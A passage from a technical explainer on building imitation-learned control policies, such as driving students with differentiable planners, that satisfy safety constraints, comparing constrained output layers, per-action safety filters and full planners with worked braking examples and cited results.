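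Suppose the earlier layers of the network compute a target $t$, and the last layer minimises $(z-t)^2$ subject to $z \le 1$. The output is the smaller of $t$ and 1, so it never exceeds 1, however badly the network extrapolates. The fourth premise of the case against inheritance, that nothing enforces the constraint in unfamiliar states, is therefore false for this student.

Hartmann and Naghizadeh built a driving student of this kind in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control*. Their teacher was a network that had learned to drive by trial and error, without explicit constraints. To make the student, they kept most of this network but replaced its output layer with a planner that looks one second ahead. At every step, they give the planner straight lines for the edges of the road and ellipses around the four nearest vehicles. They trained the student with DAgger and an ordinary action-matching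 loss, so it learned the teacher's driving style under constraints the engineers had supplied.

The benefit was clearest on scenes from the Waymo dataset, which neither the teachers nor the students had seen in training. The students left the road 16% to 26% less often than their teachers. The combined rate of collisions and road departures was 5.9% for the stronger teacher and 4.6% for its student. A student with the same small planner but no road or vehicle constraints also had a rate of 5.9%, so the constraints probably caused the improvement.

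They didn't eliminate violations, partly because the planner has slack. That slack carries a proportional penalty, which is exact only if it is large enough compared with the rest of the objective, and here the network controls the rest. Suppose the last layer minimises

$$q\,(z-2)^2 + 100\,\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad z \le 1 + \xi, \quad \xi \ge 0,$$

and the network chooses $q$. The output is 1 as long as $q$ is at most 50, but it rises to 1.5 when $q = 100$. A network that is trained only to match the teacher's actions can therefore weaken the constraint whenever the teacher's action would break it.

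This happened in an early version, in which the penalty was 100 per unit of slack. The network learned weights that added up to about 825 per planning step. Hartmann and Naghizadeh fixed the problem by holding the sum of the weights constant. The network could still divide that sum among the parts of the objective. It could also make some steps of the plan count more than others, but this scaled the slack penalty by the same factor. With one training run per version, the failure rate on a set of CARLA scenes was 11% for the early version and 5% for the final one.

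The same experiments show that adding a constraint can do harm if the student didn't train with it. When Hartmann and Naghizadeh added road and vehicle constraints to a student trained without them, its failure rate rose from 4.5% to 30.7%. The network had learned to set targets for a planner that didn't have to obey those constraints. Adding a constraint to an ordinary planner is usually safer, because someone has written its objective with the constraints in mind.

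Because the planner's horizon is short, avoiding a crash also depends on the network. The student's car can brake at up to 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but its planner covers only the next 20 metres. If the car is travelling at that speed with a wall 30 metres ahead, the plan satisfies every constraint even though a crash is already inevitable. The car stays out of such states only if the network sets a lower target speed in time, which it learned to do by copying the teacher.

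Solving a small planning problem also slows training. Each example took eight to ten times as long as it did with an ordinary output layer. On the road, the solver would run a fixed 125 inner iterations per decision, so its computing time would be predictable, but it may stop before finding the best plan.

### Checking every action as the system runs

A safety filter checks each action the student outputs, without changing the student itself. For the braking car, the filter can use the safe set directly. It accepts an action if the next state still satisfies $v^2 \le 16d$, and otherwise replaces the action with the gentlest braking that keeps the next state in the safe set.

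If the student never brakes and the car starts 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, this filter lets the car coast for 0.3 seconds, brakes at 1.9 m/s² for one step, and then brakes at the full 8 m/s² until the car stops at the wall. The ride is uncomfortable, but the car satisfies the constraint even though the student does nothing to satisfy it.

The guarantee follows from the definition of the safe set. From any state in the set, at least one allowed action leads to another state in the set. The filter always chooses such an action, so a car that starts in the set never leaves it, whatever the student proposes. For most machines, nobody has a formula for the safe set. A filter can instead accept an action only if a backup plan, like the braking manoeuvre in Cao and Borrelli's racing filter, would be safe afterwards. If no new action passes at the next step, the machine follows the last backup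 plan found to be safe.

The filter needs a correct model and accurate measurements, as a planner does. If the brakes deliver only 80% of the braking the filter commands, the car in this example hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. With the same fault, the braking planner hits the wall at only 1.9 m/s because it starts to brake earlier. A filter that intervenes as late as possible leaves no room for errors, so in practice it needs a margin too.

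Training behind a filter doesn't give a policy this guarantee. The student that never brakes also never crashes while the filter is on, so training based only on crashes wouldn't correct it. Without the filter, it hits the wall at 10 m/s. Training the student on the filter's corrections helps, but Cao and Borrelli's clone of a filtered planner still broke the track limits when it drove on its own. The proof holds only if something checks each action before the car carries it out, and nothing checks the clone's actions.

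Keeping the filter can have little effect on performance. Cao and Borrelli's racing filter added only about 1% to the planner's lap time. The filter does require more computation, since it may have to predict as many as 855 states for one decision. Filtering is still easier than planning, because the filter only has to find a safe action close to the proposed one, not the best plan.

For a student that works from camera images, the harder requirement may be supplying the information a filter needs. Wu and colleagues object that filters for robot arms need the locations of objects, which the student itself may not have to estimate. Getting those locations can require extra sensors or another vision model on every robot, which is why they moved the constraints into training.

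A filter may also achieve very little when its information about the surroundings is poor, and its proof doesn't cover obstacles that were never detected. While developing Hydra-MDP, Li and colleagues took a student trained only by imitation and screened its candidate plans with explicit rules, using positions estimated by a vision system. With 4,096 candidates, the overall score rose only from 79.7 to 79.9. Learned scores raised it to 82.6 with the same sensors.

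The remaining option is to keep the whole planner and start it from the student's proposal, the first of LeCun's two suggested uses for a policy module. This preserves the planner's guarantee as long as the planner finishes in time or has a safe plan to fall back on. To keep the guarantee, a student that hands over control in unfamiliar states also needs the planner on standby.

### Which of these students are still purely reactive

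A purely reactive policy turns the current observation into an action without any search. PILOT's drones and PACT's robot arms count as reactive here because their constraints affect only training and the network alone determines the action. The compressed ACAS Xu comes close, since it compares five scores and uses a short formula for the one rule it calculates separately.

Hydra-MDP falls between a reactive policy and a planner. It compares thousands of plans before it acts, as a planner does, but it takes them from a fixed list and scores them with a network instead of simulating what each would lead to. Differentiable MPC is not reactive, since it solves an optimisation problem at every step. A student with a predictive safety filter is not reactive either, even if the student alone is.

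The distinction matters for LeCun's proposed agent, which uses its fast mode partly to free its only world model for other tasks. A filter on the fast policy would have to run that world model at every step to predict where each action leads. Learned scores would leave the world model free, but the guardrail would then be a trained network, which can be wrong in the unfamiliar states where the agent needs it.
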